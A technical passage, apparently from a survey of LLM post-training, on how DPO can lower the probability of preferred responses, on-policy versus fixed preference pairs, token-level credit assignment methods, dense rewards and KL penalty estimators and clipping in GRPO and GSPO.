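| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
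| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure", "maybe", "no", "never" |

The falls in probability range from 0.21 to 0.96. The largest did little harm, because the probability went to the same word with different capitals or a leading space. The harm came when the preferred and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes". Models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning showed similar results, so the order of training can't fully explain them.

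The paper's explanation starts from how a model computes logits. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state. Training on the pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token's meaning.

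A one-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose "Yes" is at +2, "No" at −2 and "Never" at −3. The difference between "No" and "Never" is −2 − (−3) = +1, so the hidden state moves in the positive direction. For each unit it moves, the logit of "Yes" rises by 2, that of "No" falls by 2 and that of "Never" falls by 3. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both. If these are the only three tokens, the probability of "No" falls whenever "Yes" starts more than a quarter as likely as "Never".

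If every logit could move independently, the update on this pair would always raise the probability of the preferred token. Displacement, a fall in the probability of the preferred token or response, arises because tokens share a hidden state and responses share weights. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, compared the gradients of the log-probabilities of whole preferred and rejected responses in UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, using a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B model. The two gradients had a positive dot product in 71.4 per cent of test pairs, so a small step that lowered the probability of the rejected response also tended to lower that of the preferred one.

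Razin and colleagues used the same reasoning to derive a score for finding harmful pairs before training, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). To compute it, they add up the hidden states along each response, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher the score, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell, and on the lowest-scoring subsets it rose. Neither the edit distance between the texts nor the similarity of their last hidden states predicted the drops in probability.

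Their most worrying result comes from training models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two responses per prompt from the model itself and had a judge model label them. In over 70 per cent of pairs, both responses were refusals. When only one was a refusal, it was the preferred response. Yet after DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on test prompts. Penalising one refusal in a pair had made refusals in general less likely.

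A rejected response that is already unlikely can also cause trouble, because penalising it moves probability mostly to alternatives that were already likely, as with failed rollouts in RLVR. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) summarises work by Ren and Sutherland, which found that these penalties dominate DPO's gradient and concentrate probability on the most likely token at each position. This is called the squeezing effect. DPO can keep penalising a response after it becomes very unlikely, because the response stays in the dataset and its weight depends on the margin, not on how often the model would still write it. In on-policy RLVR, the penalty stops once the response no longer appears in the samples.

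### Ways of keeping the preferred response likely

The simplest remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss that rewards a high probability for the preferred response. In the numerical example, this breaks the tie in favour of log-ratios of +2 and −3. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the SFT term prevented the fall in refusal rates, but keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. Most of the original pairs were therefore unsuitable for plain DPO. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* also reports that preferred responses largely kept their likelihood with an SFT term, though it has no run without the term.

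Yang and colleagues instead multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a number f slightly below 1. With f = 0.95, log-ratios of +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one give a margin of 0.1 × (2 + 2.85) = 0.485, while −8 and −13 give 0.1 × (−8 + 12.35) = 0.435. Lowering both log-ratios by the same amount now increases the loss.

The team proves that, compared with DPO, one step of the modified training changes both the preferred response's log-probability and a smoothed measure of correct ranking in proportion to 1 − f. On their data, the first change was positive and the second negative, so a smaller f gives preferred responses more probability but separates them less well from rejected ones. With f = 0.95, the model's perplexity on preferred test responses was 4.5, against 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so those probabilities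 were about 0.22 and 0.05.

The benefits for the model's own writing are less clear. The team tried 16 settings, some with a fixed f and some with f changing during training. On MT-Bench, where a GPT model grades conversations, seven settings beat DPO for Llama 3-8B and three for Qwen 2-7B. A fixed f of 0.9 raised Llama's score from 6.51 to 6.74 but lowered Qwen's from 6.88 to 6.73. At 0.5, both models did clearly worse than with DPO. Setting f to 1.05, which penalises the rejected response more strongly than DPO, soon made Llama produce unreadable text.

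Another approach changes the loss by replacing the KL divergence in the shared objective with a different measure. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tested one such loss, SquareDPO, by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries. Of the preferred responses that had become less likely after one epoch of DPO, 99.99 per cent became even less likely in the second. With SquareDPO, the figure was 10.91 per cent.

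The preferred response can become less likely during part of training and still end up more likely than it was at the start. *ACPO* (2026) tracked DPO on a model that processes images and text. The implicit reward of preferred responses, β times their log-ratio, rose at first and then fell to about +2, while that of rejected responses fell to −25. Because +2 is positive, the preferred responses were still more likely than under the reference model.

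### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

For each prompt, the loss depends on the probabilities of only two responses, so it doesn't matter how the model divides the remaining probability among the others. Suppose that the reference answers "No" 60 per cent of the time, "Never" 30 per cent and "Yes" 10 per cent, and that the only pair prefers "No" to "Never". With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.474 for a model that answers "No" 89.7 per cent of the time, "Never" 0.3 per cent and "Yes" 10 per cent. The loss is also 0.474 for a model that answers "No" just under 10 per cent of the time, "Never" 0.03 per cent and "Yes" 90 per cent.

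DPO has the same solution as the shared objective only if the comparisons cover the responses the policy might write. A fixed dataset can't ensure this, since training moves probability to responses that may not be in it. The dataset may also lack the model's own errors, in which case any change in what the model writes after them is a side effect of training on other text.

Fresh sampling helps close the gap. In on-policy DPO, the current model or a recent checkpoint writes both responses, a judge labels them, and the process repeats as the model changes. Once a model answers "Yes" 90 per cent of the time, about 18 per cent of its fresh pairs will contain one "Yes" and one "No", and training on them will push "Yes" back down. Most of the other pairs will contain "Yes" twice and give no useful contrast.

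*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of the benefit based on coverage, which is how well the sampling policy's responses represent those of the target policy. It argues that, with large enough batches, each update produces a policy with better coverage, so the next batch gives a more accurate update. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise that takes less compute, in which developers generate one batch of responses before training and mix it with existing off-policy pairs.

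However, one batch from the starting model may not be enough. The refusal pairs that did so much damage were on-policy when Razin and colleagues collected them, but the models usually refused then, so most pairs contained no harmful response to penalise. Fresh samples taken after refusals began to fall would have contained more harmful responses.

The results of DPO also depend on which model wrote each response in a pair. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) compared responses to 2,000 prompts and found that every starting model tested gave higher probability to its own responses than to off-policy ones. *InCo-DPO* (2025) tried pairing a stronger model's good response with the trained model's own worse one, discarding pairs in which the stronger model's response had the lower reward. This gave worse results than purely on-policy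 pairs. The paper's explanation is that always rejecting the model's own text distorts the preferences. The model may also have learned to tell the two models' styles apart, which would lower the loss without improving the answers.

### DPO for reasoning models

Displacement should be especially harmful in mathematics, where few answers are correct and probability that leaves a correct response will often go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this argument and cites several earlier studies in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning. Two attempts by the same model at the same problem may also be very similar, and similar pairs cause the most displacement.

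Yet Ettinger and colleagues reported that DPO raised the benchmark average of Olmo 3's development model. The responses in each pair came from two models of very different strength, which may have prevented the worst displacement. This would fit Razin and colleagues' results. Pairs with a large contrast are safer to train on, but they give less precise information about how to recover from a particular error than pairs that differ only after that error.

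Developers can also label reasoning pairs by whether the final answer is correct, which gives DPO the same training signal as RLVR. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) uses this as a baseline and updates the model in rounds from a buffer of 50,000 pairs. For long reasoning, the paper favours an iterative form of DPO on individual steps over GRPO, because a single final reward may not show where an error occurred and generating complete rollouts takes a lot of compute. Its DPO baseline has the same problem with locating errors, because it ignores intermediate steps.

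*OffSeeker* (2026) also uses DPO for cost reasons, to train agents for long research tasks. It samples several attempts per task from a fine-tuned model, pairs the two best with the two worst, and keeps about 21,000 pairs. This puts the model's own failures in the data and avoids running the agent during DPO, but the pairs aren't updated as the policy changes.

Comparisons between DPO and GRPO are hard to interpret when the data differ as well as the loss. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained four Qwen2.5 models with each method on school mathematics. DPO used a public set of 1,200 pairs, while GRPO used groups of generated responses, so a gap in their results could come from either the loss or the source of the text. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a broader move in reasoning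 models from DPO-style training towards verifiable rewards, long reasoning and tool use. This move has a clear advantage for learning to recover from errors, because the policy keeps encountering its own current mistakes and is scored on what it does after them.

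## Methods that divide the credit more finely

Giving every token in a rollout the same credit works on average, but it takes many rollouts for the noise to cancel. A survey by Zhang (2026), *From Reasoning to Agentic*, lists 56 methods from January 2024 to July 2026 that try to estimate the advantage of each token or step separately. One final reward doesn't contain enough information for these estimates. The extra information can come from a trained critic, newly sampled continuations, a model that scores steps, or the policy's own probabilities.

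### A critic that estimates values

PPO trains a critic alongside the policy. The critic outputs an estimate V of a prefix's value, and training moves V towards the reward that the rollout eventually earned. Similar prefixes sometimes lead to success and sometimes to failure, so V settles near their average reward. The trainer then computes a temporal-difference (TD) error for each token:

δ_t = r_t + V(prefix + token) − V(prefix)

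Here r_t is the reward at that token, which is zero until the end of the response, and V is zero once the response is over. In the failed primes rollout, a perfect critic's TD errors would match the true advantages: +0.1 up to the running total of 28, −0.5 for writing 31, and −0.2 for the text after it.

Suppose a less accurate critic outputs 0.7 both before and after 31. The TD error for 31 is then zero, and the whole loss of 0.7 falls on later tokens. To limit this problem, PPO usually adds up later TD errors with shrinking weights:

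A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and leave the final reward minus V(prefix). The critic is then only a baseline, so its mistakes can't bias the average update, but the advantage estimate is noisier. With λ = 0.95, a TD error 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.6 per cent, so the credit for an early mistake depends almost entirely on the critic's estimates soon after it.

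Zhang notes that researchers still debate how good such critics are for language models. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, fitted a simple critic, a regression on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its mean squared error was 0.057 and the target values had a variance of 0.076, so it explained about a quarter of the variance. Some of that may come from predicting which problems were hard rather than which attempts were going wrong.

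Even an excellent critic wouldn't by itself teach the policy to judge its own prefix. The critic's output scales the updates to the policy's weights, but the policy doesn't receive that output as input, and developers usually discard the critic after training. If V drops at 31, the update makes 31 less likely after "28 + 13 =". The policy may then make fewer errors without getting better at catching them. As with plain outcome rewards, it can learn to reserve "wait" for errors if its own activations differ between 31 and 41. Some implementations share layers between the critic and the policy, so training the critic may also add information about failure to the policy's hidden states, though the policy might not use it.

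### Sampling new continuations

VinePPO replaces the critic with sampling. The trainer cuts a finished rollout into steps and has the policy write several new continuations from each boundary. The fraction that reach the right answer estimates the value of the prefix. A step's advantage is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it, and every token in the step gets that advantage.

Suppose 6 of 8 continuations succeed from the prefix before a step, and 2 of 8 from the prefix after it. The estimated values are 0.75 and 0.25, so the step's estimated advantage is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. The standard error of each value is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 8) ≈ 0.15, and the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large, about 0.22. A 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.9 to −0.1, so the step was probably harmful, but the size of the harm is very uncertain. If the true value were 0.75 both before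 and after the step, chance alone would give an estimate of −0.25 or lower about one time in five. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations.

Sampling these continuations takes many extra tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token response has ten equal steps. One continuation from each of the nine boundaries between steps would take about 900, 800 and so on down to 100 tokens, or 4,500 in total. Eight continuations per boundary would take 36,000. If steps stay 100 tokens long, a 10,000-token response needs almost 400 extra tokens for every token in the response.

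According to Singh and colleagues' summary, VinePPO sampled nine continuations at every step, outperformed GRPO, and reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time, including the time spent on sampling. The related methods SPO-tree and TreeRL train on the continuations instead of discarding them.

Returning to an earlier point is harder when the model acts through tools, because copying the text doesn't restore the files or websites that the model has changed. Zhang proves that comparing continuations gives an unbiased estimate of an action's effect if both branches start from the same restored state and run under the same conditions. Comparing logged attempts doesn't have this guarantee. Suppose a hidden fault is present in half of the runs, an agent restarts the server in exactly those runs, and every run succeeds. Restarting may have rescued the faulty runs, or it may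 have been unnecessary in them and would have broken the healthy ones. The logs are identical in both cases, so they can't show even whether restarting deserves positive or negative credit.

### Models that score steps

A process reward model (PRM) scores the steps of a solution. To train one, developers collect solutions and label each step, either by asking people whether it is correct or by sampling continuations from it. They then train the model to predict these labels. During reinforcement learning, the PRM scores each new step, and the trainer combines those scores with the final reward. Developers do most of the labelling before reinforcement learning starts, so the method needs no new continuations for each rollout.

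What a step's score means depends on how the step was labelled. A person would mark 28 + 13 = 31 as wrong, even if the policy often recovers from such errors. Labels from continuations measure the policy's chance of success from that step, so the same step would score higher for a policy that often rechecks its sums. The next line, 31 + 17 = 48, is correct arithmetic on a wrong total, and human labellers would need a rule for whether to mark it wrong. Zhang treats both critics and PRMs as proxies for credit unless researchers have calibrated them against real continuations or interventions.

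Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, trained a reward model, Q-RM, to score individual tokens. It learns from preferences between responses, without labels for steps or tokens. Compared with using a reward model that scores whole responses, training with Q-RM raised average accuracy on mathematics by 5.85 points with PPO and 4.70 with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method. It also converged 12 times faster on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The baseline was a learned reward model, so these gains don't show how Q-RM would compare with an exact answer checker.

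### Signals from the policy's own probabilities

The methods that need the least computation use only the policy's next-token probabilities to decide how much of the final reward each token should receive. He and colleagues based HAPO on their result that entropy limits how much information a token can carry about the outcome. HAPO increases the size of the advantage at tokens with above-average entropy and reduces it at the others, without changing its sign. For an advantage of +1.73, a token one standard deviation above the average entropy gets +1.90 and one equally far below gets +1.56. In a failed rollout, high-entropy tokens therefore receive a larger penalty.

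Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measure uncertainty by the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. Where the gap is small, their method, MCPO, gives the token more of the reward in a success and less of the penalty in a failure. In their example, three tokens have gaps of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.20. MCPO multiplies the advantage at these tokens by 0.43, 0.86 and 1.71 in a success, and by 1.71, 0.86 and 0.43 in a failure. If 31 was a close call against 41, MCPO penalises it less than the confident tokens around it, whereas HAPO penalises it more.

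The two methods differ less on average than this suggests. Suppose the weight depends only on the prefix and on whether the rollout succeeded. Once the part shared by all possible next tokens cancels, the average push on a token is its true advantage times (a · A₊ + b · A₋), where a and b are the weights in successes and failures, and A₊ and A₋ are the sizes of the corresponding advantages. On a problem solved 60 per cent of the time, A₊ = 0.4 and A₋ = 0.6 without division by the standard deviation. MCPO's weights at the most uncertain positions are 4 and 0.25 before rescaling, which gives 4 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 1.75, compared with 1 for a confident token. MCPO therefore speeds up learning at uncertain positions on this problem, as HAPO does. On a problem solved 90 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.63, so MCPO slows learning at those positions.

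Other methods compare the policy's probabilities with and without extra information in the prompt. SC-GRPO, which Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Learning from Own Solutions*, starts with an ordinary group of rollouts. If at least two are correct and at least one is wrong, the trainer puts another, correct rollout in the prompt as a demonstration for each rollout in the group. The model recomputes its next-token probabilities for the original text without generating anything new. At each token, the trainer computes D, the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the demonstration, and multiplies the GRPO update by D / (D + c). The constant c is normally the 75th percentile of D in the batch, so a token at that percentile keeps half its update and a token with nine times that divergence keeps 90 per cent.

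He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They recomputed token probabilities in 400 rollouts twice, once after telling the model that the solution was brilliant and correct, and once after telling it that the solution was terrible and wrong. Of the tokens whose probabilities changed noticeably under both prompts, more than 91 per cent changed in the same direction. The largest changes were often at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Therefore", while digits and operators hardly changed. Their method, CSCR, reduces the weight of prompt-sensitive tokens by up to 20 per cent and rescales the rest to keep the average weight unchanged.

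| Method | Tokens given more weight | Model | GRPO | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAPO | uncertain ones | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.8 | 48.6 |
| MCPO | close calls in successes, confident ones in failures | MiniCPM5-2B-Base | 29.4 | 36.0 |
| SC-GRPO | those sensitive to a correct solution | Qwen3-8B | 39.4 | 47.4 |
| CSCR | those insensitive to praise or criticism | Qwen3-1.7B | 49.0 | 53.7 |

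The scores are averages over five or six benchmarks, which differ between papers. SC-GRPO's benchmarks cover mathematics, code and tasks with several rounds of action, and the other papers' benchmarks cover mathematics. SC-GRPO also beat DAPO by 5.9 points, while HAPO beat DAPO by 1.4 points and the best earlier entropy-based methods by only 0.7.

The conflict between SC-GRPO and CSCR matters for corrections because CSCR gives less credit to the words that signal them. The two methods add different information to the prompt, and a worked solution could affect the prediction of 31 in a way that praise wouldn't. That difference can't fully explain the conflict, since He, Wu and Wang reached the same conclusions when they repeated their analysis with correct and incorrect reference solutions. They also found that raising the weight of sensitive tokens by up to 20 per cent improved on GRPO, though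 less than lowering it did. Lowering the weight by up to 50 per cent made training collapse. If mild changes in either direction help, the gains are weak evidence about which tokens deserve credit.

About half of SC-GRPO's gain on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench comes from an exploration bonus rather than from dividing credit. When every rollout in a group fails, the model learns nothing under GRPO, but SC-GRPO rewards rollouts that differ from a randomly chosen failure. GRPO scored 39.6, token weighting alone raised the score to 41.4, and adding the bonus raised it to 43.2.

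None of the comparisons for SC-GRPO, CSCR and MCPO holds total compute equal. SC-GRPO used the same number of rollouts and updates as GRPO, but each training step took 13 per cent longer on code and 2 per cent longer on mathematics. CSCR matched the number of updates but needed extra passes to recompute probabilities and produced somewhat longer responses. MCPO adds almost no computation per token, but its MiniCPM models wrote answers averaging 3,275 tokens, compared with 1,208 for GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues found higher accuracy in runs with longer answers and say that their experiments can't separate the effect of length from the effect of credit assignment.

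### Dense rewards with compute held equal

A reward that varies within a response is called dense. Singh and colleagues first ask what a dense reward can add beyond reweighting whole rollouts. Let q_g be the sum of the gradient terms ∇log π over all the tokens in rollout g. GRPO weights each rollout by its advantage A_g, so its update is Σ A_g q_g. Let V be the set of all updates of the form Σ c_g q_g. A dense reward adds only the part of its update that lies outside V, because reweighting whole rollouts could produce the rest.

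For example, suppose a model has three weights. One rollout has two tokens with gradients (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a second has one token with gradient (0, 0, 1). Reweighting whole rollouts can produce any update of the form (a, a, b). A dense reward that gives credits of 3 and 1 to the first rollout's tokens and 0 to the second rollout's token produces (3, 1, 0). This is the sum of (2, 2, 0), which is in V, and (1, −1, 0), which is perpendicular to everything in V.

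An update outside V isn't necessarily useful. Singh and colleagues estimated values from continuations, as VinePPO does, and compared the part of the update outside V with an independent estimate of the direction that raises accuracy. The cosine between them was 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When they shuffled the same rewards within each response, the part outside V stayed about as large, but the cosine fell to −0.01. A reward based on log-ratios between the policy and a reference, like those in DPO, also gave a cosine of −0.01.

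This alignment didn't lead to better training. In an initial study with equal numbers of updates, adding the dense reward with a small weight gave accuracy within 3 points of GRPO's. A large weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points, even though the new part of the update remained closely aligned with the independent estimate. In a separate set of 43 runs on the larger Qwen2.5-7B, no version of the dense reward beat the average gain from GRPO.

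The main experiments covered 1,668 runs on six models, including tests of other ways to improve training. The team fixed its hypotheses and main comparisons before each study. Every method had the same budget of generated tokens, which included discarded continuations, and the team also compared methods at equal GPU time. For the dense rewards, the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on difficult mathematics problems with numeric answers, using eight prompts and eight responses per prompt in each update. It cut each response at five points and sampled one, two or four continuations from each cut. It also tested the regression critic, either giving each segment the change in predicted value or using the prediction as a baseline. Accuracy is the average over eight samples for each of 200 held-out problems.

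| Dense reward | Points relative to GRPO, equal tokens | Points relative to GRPO, equal GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, change in value | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, as baseline | +0.7 | −0.7 |

After equal numbers of updates, the version with four continuations was 1.5 points ahead of GRPO. But 91 per cent of its generated tokens went into continuations, so it made only 50 updates with the token budget that gave GRPO 584. Its disadvantage is smaller at equal GPU time because the model generates the continuations but doesn't train on them. Sampling error in the values accounted for only about 4 per cent of the average squared size of the update, so using fewer continuations saved many tokens and added little noise.

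Another study allowed responses of up to 768 tokens and trained each method for as long as GRPO took to use up its token budget. The method with four continuations per cut finished 3.3 points behind GRPO. With one continuation, it finished 1.1 points behind, a gap that could be due to chance. A version modelled on VinePPO, which took four optimiser steps on each batch, also finished 1.1 points behind. The version that also trained on the continuations did worst, finishing 5.2 points behind.

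This is strong evidence against using compute for continuations in short mathematical answers, but weaker evidence for other settings. The comparisons at equal compute used models of at most 4 billion parameters, and the VinePPO variant did not use the original's nine continuations per step or its starting models, which had been fine-tuned on the task. Longer answers could favour dense rewards, because the noise from uniform credit grows with length. Raising the limit from 380 to 768 tokens reduced the loss with four continuations at equal tokens from 14.3 to 6.6 points, but it also reduced the share of initial responses that were cut off from 73 to 20 per cent, so the smaller loss may have had little to do with credit.

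Singh and colleagues didn't test HAPO, MCPO, SC-GRPO or CSCR, which avoid most of this computation because they need no continuations. They found that doubling the learning rate raised plain GRPO's accuracy by 1.9 points on Qwen3-0.6B but lowered it on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Some of the gains from reweighting tokens could therefore come from faster learning than the GRPO baseline's settings allowed. Ruling this out would require a comparison with a retuned baseline.

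## Penalties for moving away from earlier behaviour

Besides the reward, the losses used in RLVR usually contain terms that keep the model close to earlier versions of itself. These terms compare models with each other and don't check whether the text is correct, so they don't keep a response from going wrong.

### Three departures called "off-distribution"

Researchers use "off-distribution" for at least three situations. The policy may have moved away from its reference, the frozen copy from earlier in training. It may have moved away from the sampler, the slightly older copy that wrote the current batch of rollouts. Or the reasoning in a rollout may have gone wrong, for example by including the error 28 + 13 = 31.

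In GRPO's original form, which Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, each token contributes

min[ ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ] − βD

A is the rollout's advantage. The importance ratio ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the sampler, and clipping limits how far training can push that ratio. D estimates the current policy's divergence from the reference, which the βD term penalizes. No term measures errors in the text directly, so they affect the loss only through A, and only if they change the final reward.

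At the start of training, the policy, the sampler and the reference are the same model, so D = 0 and ρ = 1 even if the model writes 31 and the rollout is failing. Later in training, D measures how differently the policy and the reference continue from the prefix ending in 31. If the reference tends to continue to 48, the penalty discourages the policy from stopping to correct the sum.

If the comparison model were good at recovering from mistakes, the penalty would encourage recovery. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student to match the predictions of larger teachers. Comparing predictions on the student's own text instead of the teacher's raised average accuracy by 1.80 points overall, and by 3.55 points when training used up to 4,096 tokens per response. The student's text includes its own mistakes, so the teacher's predictions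 may have taught it how to correct some of them. The experiments measured accuracy, entropy and length, but not recovery.

### What the penalty costs at one token

Each sampled token adds β · log(π / π_ref) to the KL penalty, where π and π_ref are the token's probabilities under the policy and the reference model.

Suppose at some point the reference writes "wait" with probability 0.05 and the policy does so with probability 0.5. When the policy writes "wait", the penalty is β · log 10, or 2.3β. With β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.023, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. It is the same whether "wait" follows 31 or 41. When the policy writes something else, the log-ratio is log(0.5 / 0.95) = −0.64, which gives a small bonus. The average log-ratio, 0.5 × 2.30 − 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.83, is the KL divergence at that position.

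The penalty does not depend on correctness, but it can still favour selective correction. The primes problem has seven additions. A policy that raises the probability of "wait" to 0.5 after every addition incurs a penalty of about 7 × 0.83β = 5.8β per rollout. A policy that raises it only after an error incurs 0.83β, and only in rollouts that contain an error. If both policies recover equally often, the selective one scores higher on the objective. The difference is only about 0.05 at β = 0.01, and it disappears at β = 0, the setting used for Olmo 3.

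### Estimating the divergence

An exact calculation needs both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Trainers usually save memory by estimating the divergence from the sampled token alone. With r = π_ref / π, the three common estimators are

k1 = −log r,  k2 = ½(log r)²,  k3 = r − 1 − log r

The table applies them to the "wait" example, treating all other tokens as one.

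| Estimator | "wait" (r = 0.1) | Anything else (r = 1.9) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 2.30 | −0.64 | 0.83 |
| k2 | 2.65 | 0.21 | 1.43 |
| k3 | 1.40 | 0.26 | 0.83 |

The estimators k1 and k3 equal the true KL divergence on average, but k2 does not. Many trainers prefer k3 to k1 because it is never negative and usually varies less.

A trainer can subtract the divergence estimate from the reward, where it acts as a fixed number multiplying ∇log π, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. The two methods give different updates because the policy affects the divergence through both the log-ratios and how often it samples each token, and differentiating the estimate accounts only for the log-ratios.

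Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derived the average gradient of each loss when the samples come from the current policy. The gradient of k1 is ∇log π, which averages to zero, so k1 adds noise but no penalty. The gradient of k2 averages to the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref), the divergence in the shared objective, even though k2's value is wrong. The gradient of k3 averages to the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), which swaps the two models. Most papers call KL(π ‖ π_ref) the reverse KL and KL(π_ref ‖ π) the forward KL, but Tang and Munos use "reverse" for the second. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) lists the same three results, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) confirms those for k1 and k3 but omits k2.

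In the "wait" example, the average downward push on the logit of "wait" is 0 with k1, 0.74 with k2 and 0.45 with k3. If the reference probability were 0.0001 instead of 0.05, the push would be 2.30 with k2 but only 0.50 with k3. If "wait" had instead fallen from 0.5 under the reference to 0.001 under the policy, the average upward push would be 0.007 with k2 and 0.50 with k3. Used as a loss, k3 therefore pushes less strongly than k2 against new habits and much more strongly to restore old ones. The restoring push is noisy, though, because it comes from the rare occasions when the policy still samples the token.

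Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 both as a loss and in the reward, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics. Using k1 as a loss made several runs unstable, and using k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried. Training was stable with k3 as a loss and with k1 in the reward. Using k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient for the whole response, and at β = 0.05 it gave better results than k3 as a loss. The relative improvement was 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on science questions for Qwen, and 16 and 4 per cent for Llama.

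It's less clear which direction of KL is better. Yao and colleagues got better results with reverse KL on a small model, whereas Zhang and Ba generally did better with forward KL. In Zhao and colleagues' distillation experiments, reverse KL gave higher accuracy at first but left the student with very little entropy, which leaves reinforcement learning few alternatives to compare. With the 4B teacher and long training on the student's own text, the reverse-KL student's score on a mathematics benchmark then fell from about 45 to 36 per cent during GRPO, while the forward-KL student's rose from about 40 to 45.

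### Importance ratios and clipping

Trainers often generate a large batch of rollouts and update the weights on one part of it at a time. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) splits each batch into four. After the first update, the remaining rollouts come from a slightly outdated policy, and the importance ratio ρ adjusts for the difference. If the sampler wrote "wait" with probability 0.05 and the current policy would write it with probability 0.06, then ρ = 1.2 and the token gets 1.2 times the weight in the update.

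Zheng and colleagues used a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.27 for GRPO. Suppose the ratio of the new probability of "wait" to its old probability has reached 1.4. In a successful rollout with an advantage of +1.73, the unclipped term is 1.4 × 1.73 = 2.42 and the clipped term is 1.27 × 1.73 = 2.20. GRPO uses the smaller term, which here is the clipped one. That term doesn't change with the weights, so the token's gradient is zero. In a failed rollout with an advantage of −0.58, the unclipped term is −0.81 and the clipped term is −0.74. The unclipped term is smaller, so training can still lower the probability of "wait". Clipping blocks an update only when the token's probability has already moved past the limit in the direction of that update.

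Clipping limits how much the policy changes per batch, but not how much it changes in total. Each new batch is sampled from the updated policy, so its ratios start at 1 again. If the probability of "wait" rose by a factor of 1.27 with each batch, it would go from 0.05 to over 0.5 in ten batches. The reference penalty would then be 2.3β or more for every "wait", but clipping would not penalize the accumulated change. Even the per-batch limit is approximate, because updates to other tokens can push a token's ratio past it.

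Clipping also limits rare tokens much more tightly in absolute terms. A token with probability 0.001 reaches the upper limit after gaining 0.00027, while one at 0.9 can lose 0.18 before reaching the lower limit. If a model rarely writes corrections at first, clipping slows the rise in their probability even when they help.

### One ratio for the whole response

Zheng and colleagues object that a token's ratio rests on a single sample from the next-token distribution, so it can't correct for the difference between two distributions. In their view, it adds noise that builds up over long responses. Their method, group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), uses one ratio per response:

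s = [ π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ]^(1/T)

π_old is the sampler and T is the number of tokens, so s is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose one token in a successful 1,000-token response has doubled in probability and the rest haven't changed. Then s = 2^(1/1000) ≈ 1.0007. This is outside GSPO's clipping range of 0.9997 to 1.0004, so none of the 1,000 tokens contribute to the update. In a 10,000-token response, the same change gives s ≈ 1.00007, which is within the range, so no tokens are clipped.

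In training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but scored higher with the same compute. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of many subnetworks. About 10 per cent of the experts used for a given rollout changed after each update, which made the token ratios vary widely. Unlike GSPO, GRPO needed a workaround that reused the sampler's choice of experts.

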